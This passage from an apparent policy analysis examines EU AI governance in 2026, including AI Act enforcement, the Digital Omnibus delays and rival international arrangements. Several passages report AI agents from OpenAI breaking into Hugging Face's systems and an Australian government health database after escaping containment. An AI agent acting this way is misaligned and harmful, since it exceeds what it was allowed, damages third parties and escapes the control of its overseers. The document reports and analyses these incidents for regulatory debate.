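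The exemption also fits the rest of the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when something goes on sale. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model before then. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, also excludes models used only for research and development before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

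The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This reading fits the purpose of the law, because an advanced model could do some of its worst harm before anyone buys it, and a rule that applied only from release would miss that harm. But a court will also consider the wording of Article 2(8), which does not support the Commission's reading.

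*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not intend to try them out there, so the hack was not real-world testing under the Act.

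The Commission has better arguments. The exemption covers only what happens before release, so it does little for a company whose agents were running on a model already on sale. If the model was unreleased, the company still has to assess its risks before selling it in Europe, and can hardly omit that the model once broke into another business. The Commission could also ask about the company's models already on sale, because a company that failed to contain one model may have the same weak controls around the others.

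A case about the break-in itself would also face a timing problem. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine it until 2 August, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely object to a fine for something that happened before then. Incomplete answers to the October questions, or a failure to fix known weaknesses after August, would be safer grounds for a fine.

According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would be the most valuable case for the Commission to win, since it would settle that the Act applies to internal research, but it is also the one the Commission is most likely to lose. A narrower case about how OpenAI and Anthropic manage the risks of the models they sell would be easier to prove and might lead to much the same changes in how they run their tests.

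Either way, lawmakers could end the doubt by adding one sentence to the Act saying that the duties on systemic risk apply to testing a model that can do serious harm outside the laboratory. The Commission insists that it already has "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers exist but wants more staff and political backing for the AI Office, as well as clearer rules to discourage irresponsible companies.

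Other laws do not have this gap. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). That argument applies equally to a model that is not on sale. EU law on defective products is less promising. Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue under that law that it lost control of the product against its will, which might be true of an escaped AI agent.

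### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce one part of the AI Act, lawmakers postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They did so through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as the Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco* confirms, six days before the postponed rules would have started to apply. The part on data protection was still under negotiation when the leaders met in Dublin.

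High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The table shows the main changes to the timetable.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
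| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox" where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
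| Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But the ban on sexual images, which covers "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs, is stricter than anything on the subject in the original Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists the ban as the ninth prohibited practice. The text therefore partly supports both the leaders who call the Omnibus deregulation and those who deny it.

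Legal certainty is the best argument for the delay. A company can show that it complies with the rules for high-risk systems by following official technical standards. Without those standards, it has to work out for itself what "suitable data" means and hope that the authorities agree. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, on quality management, until October 2026, and they are still writing the rest. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, adds that many member states were slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

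Cost is a weaker argument for the delay, because companies that comply in 2027 instead of 2026 still have to pay, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is a lot for a start-up with five employees and four products, but almost nothing for a bank.

Vera Lúcia Raposo makes this criticism from a business perspective. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that Brussels should have cut them rather than only giving itself more time.

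Civil society groups object for the opposite reason. Carolan reports that critics think the Omnibus favours business and weakens hard-won protections for human rights. For 16 more months, a woman rejected for a job by a faulty program cannot rely on the AI Act's requirements for that program. She can still use discrimination law and ask what data the company holds about her, but she would first have to suspect that the software was at fault. The Act was supposed to make companies look for such faults before they harmed anyone.

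On balance, the delay was justified, because rules don't protect people well if nobody knows how to follow them. A second delay would be much harder to justify. In October, about 14 months before the new date, one standard had been published. The standards bodies could easily miss that date too, and companies that expect another postponement have little reason to prepare. The governments could avoid this by deciding now that the rules will apply in December 2027 with or without the standards, and by having the Commission publish its own technical specifications if necessary.

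### Does an AI strategy need trust?

Costa's remark that an AI strategy cannot succeed without trust is the main argument offered for treating these issues as part of economic policy. The European Commission (2025) had already defended the AI Act in similar terms, arguing that a lack of trust could slow the uptake of AI. The *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) from the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and other groups, goes further, calling for Europe to make reliability and trustworthiness its defining strengths in the global race.

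The argument is that Europe gains from AI only if people use it, that they will use it only if they trust it, and that they will trust it only if someone supervises it.

The evidence that companies gain from using AI is fairly solid. The economists found a 4% rise in productivity at companies that had adopted it. Europe can also earn money by selling AI or chipmaking machines, but ASML, which makes such machines, employs only a tiny share of Europeans. Most of the possible benefit is in offices, factories and hospitals that buy AI from others.

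The link from trust to use is much weaker. For a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use a tool they have doubts about. A fifth of EU companies used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and trust in AI is unlikely to have grown by half in that time. Companies that considered AI and decided against it most often tell Eurostat that they lack the expertise.

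These averages may hide the cases Costa has in mind. People can use a chatbot to plan a holiday without trusting it much, because a mistake would do little harm. Trust probably matters much more for the uses that could most improve public services, such as reading hospital scans, where both the hospital and the patient need to trust the AI.

In the Melbourne study, 70% of respondents thought AI needs regulation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This trust is an asset for the EU, but there is little evidence that people use AI more once it is regulated.

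Comparisons between countries suggest that other factors affect AI use more than the AI Act does. In 2025, 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian companies, although the Act applies in both countries. Differences in skills, company size and earlier use of digital technology are more likely explanations. The figures also give little support to the view that the Act caused Europe's slow start. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 44% of working-age people in France used AI, compared with 28% in the United States, which has no comparable federal law. These comparisons are limited evidence of the Act's effect in either direction, because its rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply anywhere.

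Costa's argument is also hard to reconcile with the Omnibus. If supervision leads to trust and trust leads to use, postponing the high-risk rules should slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and schools, yet governments defended the delay as good for competitiveness. They can reply that rules without standards would have created confusion rather than trust. That is plausible, but it means that trust depends on whether the supervision works, and the AI Office has yet to complete its first case.

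The case for supervision should not depend on adoption at all, because AI can also harm people who do not use it. Agents that Hugging Face had not chosen to use attacked its systems, and more trust in OpenAI's product would not have protected it. The women in the Grok pictures were harmed whether or not they used Grok. A government that supervises AI only to encourage people to buy it will tend to neglect dangers to everyone else, and will be tempted to relax supervision once sales are going well.

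## What Europe could contribute to international AI governance

The last item on the Dublin agenda was what Europe could contribute to the international governance of advanced AI. Most countries have no company that builds the most capable models, so they cannot protect themselves by supervising their own industry. Australia, for example, has little say over how an American company tests its agents. In September its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

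### What governance could mean

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions that countries use to manage AI together. It can serve at least four purposes, and people who call for it often don't specify which they want.

The easiest contribution is sharing information. Governments can tell each other about accidents, attacks and new research, much as aviation authorities do after a plane crash. They first have to agree on what to report. When the UN Security Council discussed advanced AI on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

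Countries can also set common test standards. If they all use the same method to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, results from Paris and Seoul are comparable. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for such standards at the same meeting.

Agreeing on limits is harder. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries would risk much more by accepting a limit on how capable models may become, because those that obeyed it could fall behind those that did not.

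Countries that agree to limits on AI also need a way to verify that the others are keeping to them and to respond if they aren't. Inspectors can count missiles, but from the outside a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a chatbot. Governments that distrust each other may still exchange accident reports, but they are far less likely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

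### The arrangements on offer in 2026

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September, Costa said that the AI industry "cannot be regulated by a few major global companies" and that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). He wanted the UN to work partly through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This dialogue, which the newspaper calls "planned", had already met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN members invited.

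The dialogue is a long way from setting standards. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the General Assembly created it to discuss cooperation and share good practice. A panel of 40 scientists supplies it with evidence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising its work, and that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

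The UN has the advantage that nearly every country belongs to it, but the United States opposes giving it a larger role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken the same position a year earlier, when the US was the only country to object at the launch of the dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

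Demis Hassabis would start with the United States instead. In July he proposed, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that Washington set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The industry would provide most of its funding, and independent experts would sit on its board. The body would classify models as "frontier" based on their scores on a regularly updated set of tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US, wherever they were developed. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

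Hassabis had briefed European officials before he published the plan and hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

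The plan would do more of the four jobs than any rival proposal, but it guarantees Europeans no role. If Mistral built a frontier model, an American body would decide whether it could sell the model to Americans. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises the question of why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only reason Hassabis offers is access to the US market. That may be reason enough, since the EU also relies on access to its market to get foreign companies to follow its rules.

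China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, the day before Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference. Xi told the conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, a candidate for EU membership.

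WAICO's main purpose is to help poorer countries build and use AI. The conference's final text, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), also calls for countries to recognise each other's standards, for guardrails on large models and for AI that always remains under human control. It endorses a "central role" for the UN, a phrase Costa would use two months later. European diplomats could sign most of it, but it commits nobody to a particular test or limit. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which people thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments.

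WAICO still deserves to be taken seriously, because China is offering many governments the help they say they want most. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. Governments were the only group that ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

In the United States, Donald Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI signed on 29 September what Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls a four-point safety plan. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). CCTV News' *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026)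 adds that a team inside each company must fix the problems it finds, that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards, and that the text contains no penalties.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

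The EU has meanwhile been building ties with countries whose views are closer to its own. EU and Canadian leaders promised in June 2025 to connect their supercomputers and work towards matching standards for trustworthy AI, according to the Council of the EU's timeline of summits. The EU and South Korea agreed in June 2026 to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI. In his UN speech, Costa presented Partners for Multilateralism, a group that the EU has formed with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya to support international law and the UN. The group could take up AI among other subjects. Brazil's presence, two months after it signed up to WAICO, suggests that many countries do not intend to choose a side.

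| Arrangement | Main backers | Sharing information | Test standards | Limits | Verifying and enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Costa, China and most UN members | Yes | Costa's hope | No | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | Google DeepMind; the White House reviewed a similar plan | With US agencies | Its main purpose | A slowdown, if necessary | In the US market, once mandatory |
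| WAICO | China, with 29 signatories | Yes, mostly to build capacity | Encouraged | No | No |
| White House accord | Trump and six US companies | Among the companies | The companies will work on them | Each company's own | Outside auditors, no penalties |
| Like-minded countries | The EU, Canada, South Korea and others | Yes | Promised | No | No |

The United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That is good news for everyone, because nearly all the leading AI developers are in those two countries. It is also a warning to Europe that the most important arrangements may not include it.

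### What the EU brings, and what it lacks

The EU's main asset is that it can already do in its own market what Hassabis wants an American body to do later. That market is large and rich, and since August the EU has been able to enforce its law on advanced models.

In the United States, Trump signed an order in June under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. The US government's testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which entered into them voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office, by contrast, can require a provider to hand over documents.

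The office's technical staff could also contribute to common tests. The EU and ten countries agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes, which would be a natural place to develop such tests. However, the office has few safety specialists and also needs them for its cases against companies.

Incident reporting may be the most useful thing Europe can offer soon. The AI Act and a California law both require companies to report serious incidents, and California has worked with New York on how to define one. Most of the leading American developers are based in California. The EU could try to agree with the two states on a single definition and form without waiting for the White House or the UN. Companies would have less paperwork, and the reports would be comparable. Europe would first have to make its own system work, since OpenAI did not file the required report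 on the RubyGems incident, which came before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The EU lacks weight in the AI industry. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The EU shares the remaining tenth with Japan, Britain, the Gulf states and everyone else. An agreement to slow down would bind mainly American and Chinese companies, so Europe could encourage such a deal but has little of its own to offer in return.

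The EU's members also do not always agree with each other. Italy signed the American statement on AI in June, and several leaders have attacked the AI Act that Costa presents abroad as a model. The EU is only an observer at the UN, without a vote. France called the September meeting on AI as that month's president of the Security Council. The AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, which governments want to control themselves. Costa could hardly negotiate limits on autonomous weapons for them unless all 27 asked him to.

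### Do EU rules spread by themselves?

Europe might not need to negotiate much if companies applied its rules everywhere anyway. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that sells in Europe has to follow European rules. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than following those rules worldwide, the company will sell the European version everywhere. For example, an EU law required phones to have a common charging port by the end of 2024, and Apple put it on new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

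Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also protect people who cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, it must be hard or expensive for companies to treat Europe separately, and this is the condition that is doubtful for AI.

A developer trains a model once, at great cost, and sells it in many countries. If it tests the model for dangerous abilities and protects the weights from theft to comply with EU rules, those measures also cover the model that people use elsewhere. Anyone in the world can also read the summary of training data that a company publishes for Europeans. These duties ought therefore to have a strong effect outside the EU.

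Features are different, because a company can switch them off for users in Europe with a few lines of code.

The record so far is mixed. Microsoft wrote in January 2025 that it had added a ban on social scoring, one of the practices the AI Act prohibits, to its code of conduct for customers who use its generative AI. This is an example of the Brussels effect, but the ban probably made little difference to Microsoft's business, because few of its customers wanted to use AI for social scoring.

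Other companies have delayed or withheld products in Europe. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred companies based in the EU from using them directly. These cases are weaker evidence against the AI Act than they look, because Apple blamed a law on competition in digital markets and Meta's quarrel with European regulators was mostly about personal data. They do show that a large company can treat Europe separately.

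A company can also ask its own government for help. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he would work with Trump to "push back on governments around the world" that were going after American companies. He was talking mainly about social media rules, but that April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for AI models. The Commission published the code in July anyway, and Meta refused to sign it.

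Meta did sign the White House accord 14 months later. The accord's promises overlap with parts of the European code, such as checks on dangerous abilities and outside review. The break-in at Hugging Face and the public alarm that followed are a simpler explanation for this than European influence. The accord also has no penalties, which makes it easier to sign.

Governments can also copy EU law, whatever companies do. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much like the EU's high-risk category. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 and then postponed it. The Digital Omnibus has made copying awkward by delaying the EU's own high-risk duties. South Korea's duties took effect almost two years before the EU's will, although its government promised not to impose fines at first.

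The argument is therefore about half right for AI. European rules can affect the rest of the world when they govern how a company tests and guards a model, provided the company expects the Commission to enforce them. This is why the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic matter abroad. If the Commission established that EU law covers risky testing before release, it would affect what happens in Californian laboratories, and people in Australia would benefit too.

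### Would sovereignty give Europe a stronger hand?

The two halves of the Dublin agenda are connected, because building more of its own AI might give Europe influence over safety rules or might make it lose interest in them.

Sovereignty would arguably help because, with a decent substitute for American models, the Commission could credibly threaten to restrict them if negotiations failed. That threat is weak at present because everyone in the negotiation knows that European customers would suffer too. The EU's request for guaranteed access weakens it further, since the EU may go easy on those who can grant that access.

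Building AI also gets companies invited to international talks. France seated Mistral beside the American companies at the G7 summit in June, where the executives offered governments a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues for accepting the offer with changes, including a place for governments and civil society. Engineers who have trained large models are also better at spotting a test that a developer has rigged. If Europe had spare computing power, it could offer some to Kenya or Brazil, which might win more support for its safety rules than speeches about values would.

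The opposing case is that governments protect their champions, as some did in November 2023. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for the most general models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. France had Mistral to consider, and Germany had a start-up called Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of other European executives, including the head of ASML, in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. If Europeans had put €500 billion into their own AI, their leaders would be under much more pressure to keep the rules light.

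A European developer at the frontier would also add another competitor to a race that Hassabis, himself a competitor, considers too intense. Europe would lose some credibility as a fairly neutral party. It can now propose a limit on the most powerful models without being suspected of holding back a rival so that its own company can catch up.

Whether building its own AI capacity would help Europe contribute to international governance depends on what it builds. Its own testing laboratories, computers for public use and stronger cyber defences would make its regulators better informed and harder to threaten, without creating a company that profits from weak rules. The same is true of adequate substitutes for foreign AI in hospitals and ministries, which don't need the world's best model. A national champion that develops frontier models is riskier. It would strengthen Europe's position in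 a dispute with Washington, but the governments that owned or subsidised it would find reasons not to use that strength for safety. They could reduce the danger by making the AI Office independent of the ministers who fund the company, and by applying every safety rule to the company first.

### What Dublin added

Costa had spoken in favour of the UN seven weeks before the leaders discussed the matter. In Dublin they could have endorsed his position or chosen another. For instance, they could have decided whether to seek a place in an American standards body, or given the Commission a mandate to negotiate a common definition of incidents with Canada and others.

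No account of the meeting reports that they did any of this. Costa mentioned international cooperation afterwards but didn't name an institution or a limit that Europe wanted. Because he named neither, he could go on supporting the UN while Italy went on working with the Americans. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was in Dublin the day before as a guest of the European Political Community, but the leaders announced nothing with him on AI.

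Estonia and Finland offered the most practical idea, a proposal for handling serious AI incidents. It was for the EU alone, but it could easily be extended to other countries. Estonia knows the people it would have to persuade, because an Estonian diplomat, Rein Tammsaar, had co-chaired the UN dialogue in Geneva. A European system that collected reports within hours and passed them to other governments would give countries like Australia a reason to join, and they could do so without first agreeing on who should govern AI.

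## What a leaders' debate can change, and what has followed

The Estonian and Finnish proposal still needs drafting, agreement and funding for the staff who would handle the reports. The 27 leaders do almost none of that work themselves, but they can get others to start it.

Costa calls this a "political impulse", the phrase he used when he invited the leaders to their retreat on competitiveness in February 2026. The idea is in the EU treaty, which says the European Council must "provide the Union with the necessary impetus for its development". In practice, an impulse signals priorities. If a Commission department knows that all 27 leaders want something, it can claim staff and lawyers for it. Prime ministers' offices also press ministers who might otherwise have held out for another year.

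### From impulse to policy

An impulse normally becomes policy in four steps, though the order can vary:

1. The leaders ask the Commission for something, ideally by a certain date.
2. The Commission publishes a proposal. This can take weeks if officials have a draft ready, or more than a year if they don't.
3. The leaders back the plan in formal conclusions and settle the disputes that their ministers could not.
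4. Ministers, usually together with the European Parliament, adopt a law, or somebody provides the money.

The process can stall at any point. The leaders asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020. The AI Act, which contains one, became law in 2024, but the rules that depend on the definition will not apply until December 2027, more than seven years after the request.

Costa likes to hold an informal debate on a single theme before all this. He had tried it twice before Dublin, which gives two cases for judging how well it works.

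### The defence retreat of February 2025

The leaders held a retreat on defence in Brussels on 3 February 2025, with the NATO secretary general and the British prime minister as guests. They wanted ways to pay for more weapons, joint purchases to fill gaps such as air defence and ammunition, and more lending from the European Investment Bank. A year later, Costa told the leaders that the retreat had given "a strong boost" to European defence, and the dates support his claim.

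On 6 March, at a special formal meeting, they backed a plan by von der Leyen to free up as much as €800 billion. Most of that was an estimate of what governments might spend themselves if the EU relaxed its limits on their deficits. The rest was a new scheme called SAFE, under which the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to governments for defence purchases. Ministers adopted the SAFE law on 27 May, 113 days after the leaders' informal discussion.

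It is harder to say how much of this was due to the retreat. On 28 February President Trump berated President Zelenskyy on camera at the White House, and a few days later Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine. The leaders would surely have held a defence summit that March even without the February retreat. Von der Leyen had been promising a defence strategy since July 2024, and national defence budgets had been rising since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

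The retreat probably saved a few weeks. The leaders had already heard each other's positions, which must have made it easier to agree in a single day on 6 March, but the pressure to agree came mostly from Washington and Moscow.

SAFE was also quick for reasons that may not apply to AI. The Commission used an emergency clause in the treaty that lets ministers act without Parliament's consent, which Parliament later challenged in court. Because SAFE provides loans, governments did not have to argue about who would pay for whom. Nineteen of them applied, and by September the Commission had provisionally allocated all €150 billion.

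The loans are the part most worth copying. Governments could use similar loans to buy European cloud services for ministries and hospitals, which would give European companies some of the customers Macron wants for them. They could do this before the next long-term budget, though they would have to repay the money.

### The competitiveness retreat of February 2026

The second retreat, at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium on 12 February 2026, also ended without formal conclusions. A briefing for members of the European Parliament, *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat* (Papunen and Worum, 2026), lists seven points on which the leaders reached a consensus, including simpler rules, cheaper energy and more trade deals.

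Some of the requests had deadlines. Von der Leyen was to bring a plan for completing the single market to the formal meeting in March, and the measures were to be finished by the end of 2027. The leaders also wanted the first phase of the "savings and investment union", meant to channel Europeans' savings into European companies, finished by June 2026. If that deadline was missed, groups of at least nine countries might go ahead without the rest.

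Most of this work had begun long before, and the leaders were choosing among proposals that other people had written. The leaders had launched the drive for simpler rules in November 2024, and by the time of the retreat the Commission had proposed ten packages, of which lawmakers had adopted three. The Commission had also been working on the Industrial Accelerator Act, the law to favour European industry, and had postponed it several times. The two guests, the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, had both published long reports with many recommendations in 2024.

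Simplification is the easiest result to count. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, told French employers on 27 August that lawmakers had agreed six of what were by then 12 simplification packages. They had agreed three in roughly the year before the retreat and three more in the six months or so after it, so the pace did pick up. But laws proposed in 2025 would have been reaching the end of their negotiations in 2026 anyway, and the six agreed packages account for only €6 billion of the €17 billion a year that all 12 are supposed to save. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus also passed in those months, but lawmakers were rushing to pass it before the high-risk rules started to apply.

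The retreat's clearest effect was on European preference. France wanted a "buy European" rule, nine countries including Ireland and Sweden were reluctant, and Germany and Italy preferred the vaguer "Made with Europe". Macron and Merz appeared together on the day, and the leaders came to accept a preference limited to selected strategic sectors. Costa said afterwards that he had heard AI mentioned as one of them, along with defence, space, clean technology, quantum computing and payment systems. The leaders had therefore touched on protecting European AI nine months before Dublin, but only as one of several sectors.

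That was a real compromise, but it left open which products the preference would cover and how much extra a public body should pay for them. The Industrial Accelerator Act followed in March. The retreat changed nothing on joint borrowing, which Macron also wanted, because Germany still refused.

The retreats did not settle defence or competitiveness. Both were still among the topics when the European Council (2026) adopted formal conclusions on 15 and 16 October.

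On this evidence, an informal debate can speed up work already under way and narrow a quarrel between governments. It is much less clear that it can start something new or get governments to spend money they otherwise wouldn't. Both retreats also benefited from a formal meeting on the same subject about a month later, which Dublin did not have. In his invitation to the 2026 retreat, Costa had told the leaders that he meant to continue their discussion at the formal meeting.

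### What the 27 have done since Dublin

The leaders' next formal meeting, the budget summit that began on 26 November, had no item on AI and ended that night without a deal. Costa called the meeting a "necessary step" towards approval in December, according to Executive Digest's *Reunião termina sem acordo mas foi passo necessário para aval em dezembro* (2026). The leaders will try again on 17 December, one of the dates Costa had considered for the AI debate. If he had chosen it, they would now have to discuss both AI and the budget at that meeting.

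The leaders could still put a paragraph on AI into the December conclusions. It would be worth having if they used it to ask the Commission for something specific, such as the arrangements for serious incidents. But a budget deal would do far more for European AI, because the Competitiveness Fund cannot start without one.

### What the Commission has done

Von der Leyen kept her promise of a financing proposal when the Commission put forward its equity fund on 25 November. Five days later, she and Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI and a former head of the German software company SAP, presented a strategy for AI in Europe. HuffPost Greece's *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (2026) reports that the strategy contains ten measures to be carried out by 2030, six priority sectors, and proposals for reforming taxes and the welfare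 state.

A strategy like that takes much longer than 17 days to write, so the Dublin meeting did not lead to it. It may still be useful to the leaders, who had no such list in November. Taxes and welfare are mostly national matters, and EU tax laws need the agreement of every government, so the Commission cannot get far with that part of the strategy on its own.

According to the strategy, the next 12 to 18 months are critical. The next EU budget begins in January 2028, 13 months after Snabe and von der Leyen presented the strategy. If that is right, most of the critical period will be over before the new money can arrive, even if the leaders reach a deal this month.

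### The Paris meeting

On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted European leaders and company heads at the Élysée, the French president's residence. The meeting, which did not need the agreement of all 27 EU countries, produced the most concrete news since Dublin. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) names Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens as the eight companies at the centre of the meeting.

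The companies promised to speed up the development of AI in Europe. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, a sum that is hoped for rather than pledged. Unlike the Dublin meeting, the Paris meeting also led to a joint text, which the French presidency (Élysée) published as *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026).

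The main result was a new research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting it up with the Commission. It is to be a non-profit organisation that publishes its work and researches approaches beyond the large language models behind today's chatbots. The founders believe that venture capital investors want returns too soon for such research and that universities lack the computing power.

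EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners have committed €800 million in seed money over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer. The participating countries plan to give the laboratory 100 million hours of computing a year on advanced chips.

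That would keep about 11,400 chips running around the clock, roughly a ninth of what a gigafactory is supposed to have. The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough for a few hundred well-paid researchers. It would be a serious laboratory by European standards, and one good idea for building AI more cheaply could repay the cost many times over. But it isn't a rival to OpenAI, and its first partners include another American chip company.

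The laboratory does not legally exist yet. Its founders intend to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets three or more member states run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up approval.

Seven governments, the Commission and several companies could hardly have arranged all this in the 19 days after Dublin, and Macron already had the date of the Paris meeting when the leaders met in Dublin. The Dublin meeting may have helped him recruit other governments, but EFAI would very probably have come about without it.

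It is some indication of how European AI policy may develop. Germany and Italy are both founders, although nobody quoted their leaders on AI after Dublin. A group like this can act without Hungary's consent or a budget deal. But richer countries with strong technology companies are likely to join such projects first, and the poorer countries that already fear losing regional funds will see little of the benefit. Poland's membership eases that worry a little.

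### Costa's speech and the next meetings

Costa returned to AI in a speech that The Brussels Times reported on 3 December. He was speaking in Brussels at an event for EuroComment, which publishes briefings on European Council meetings. He named AI, security and the economy as the leaders' three main responsibilities. He wanted a "human-centred approach" to AI that combines innovation with fundamental rights, regulation and international cooperation, and he mentioned AI's effects on employment, privacy and human dignity.

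Costa announced no new decision in his December speech, but he gave jobs and the welfare state much more attention than he had in his steering note for Dublin, which treated AI mostly as something Europe needs to produce more of. He repeated that jobs and welfare would be a central theme of the 2027 Social Summit.

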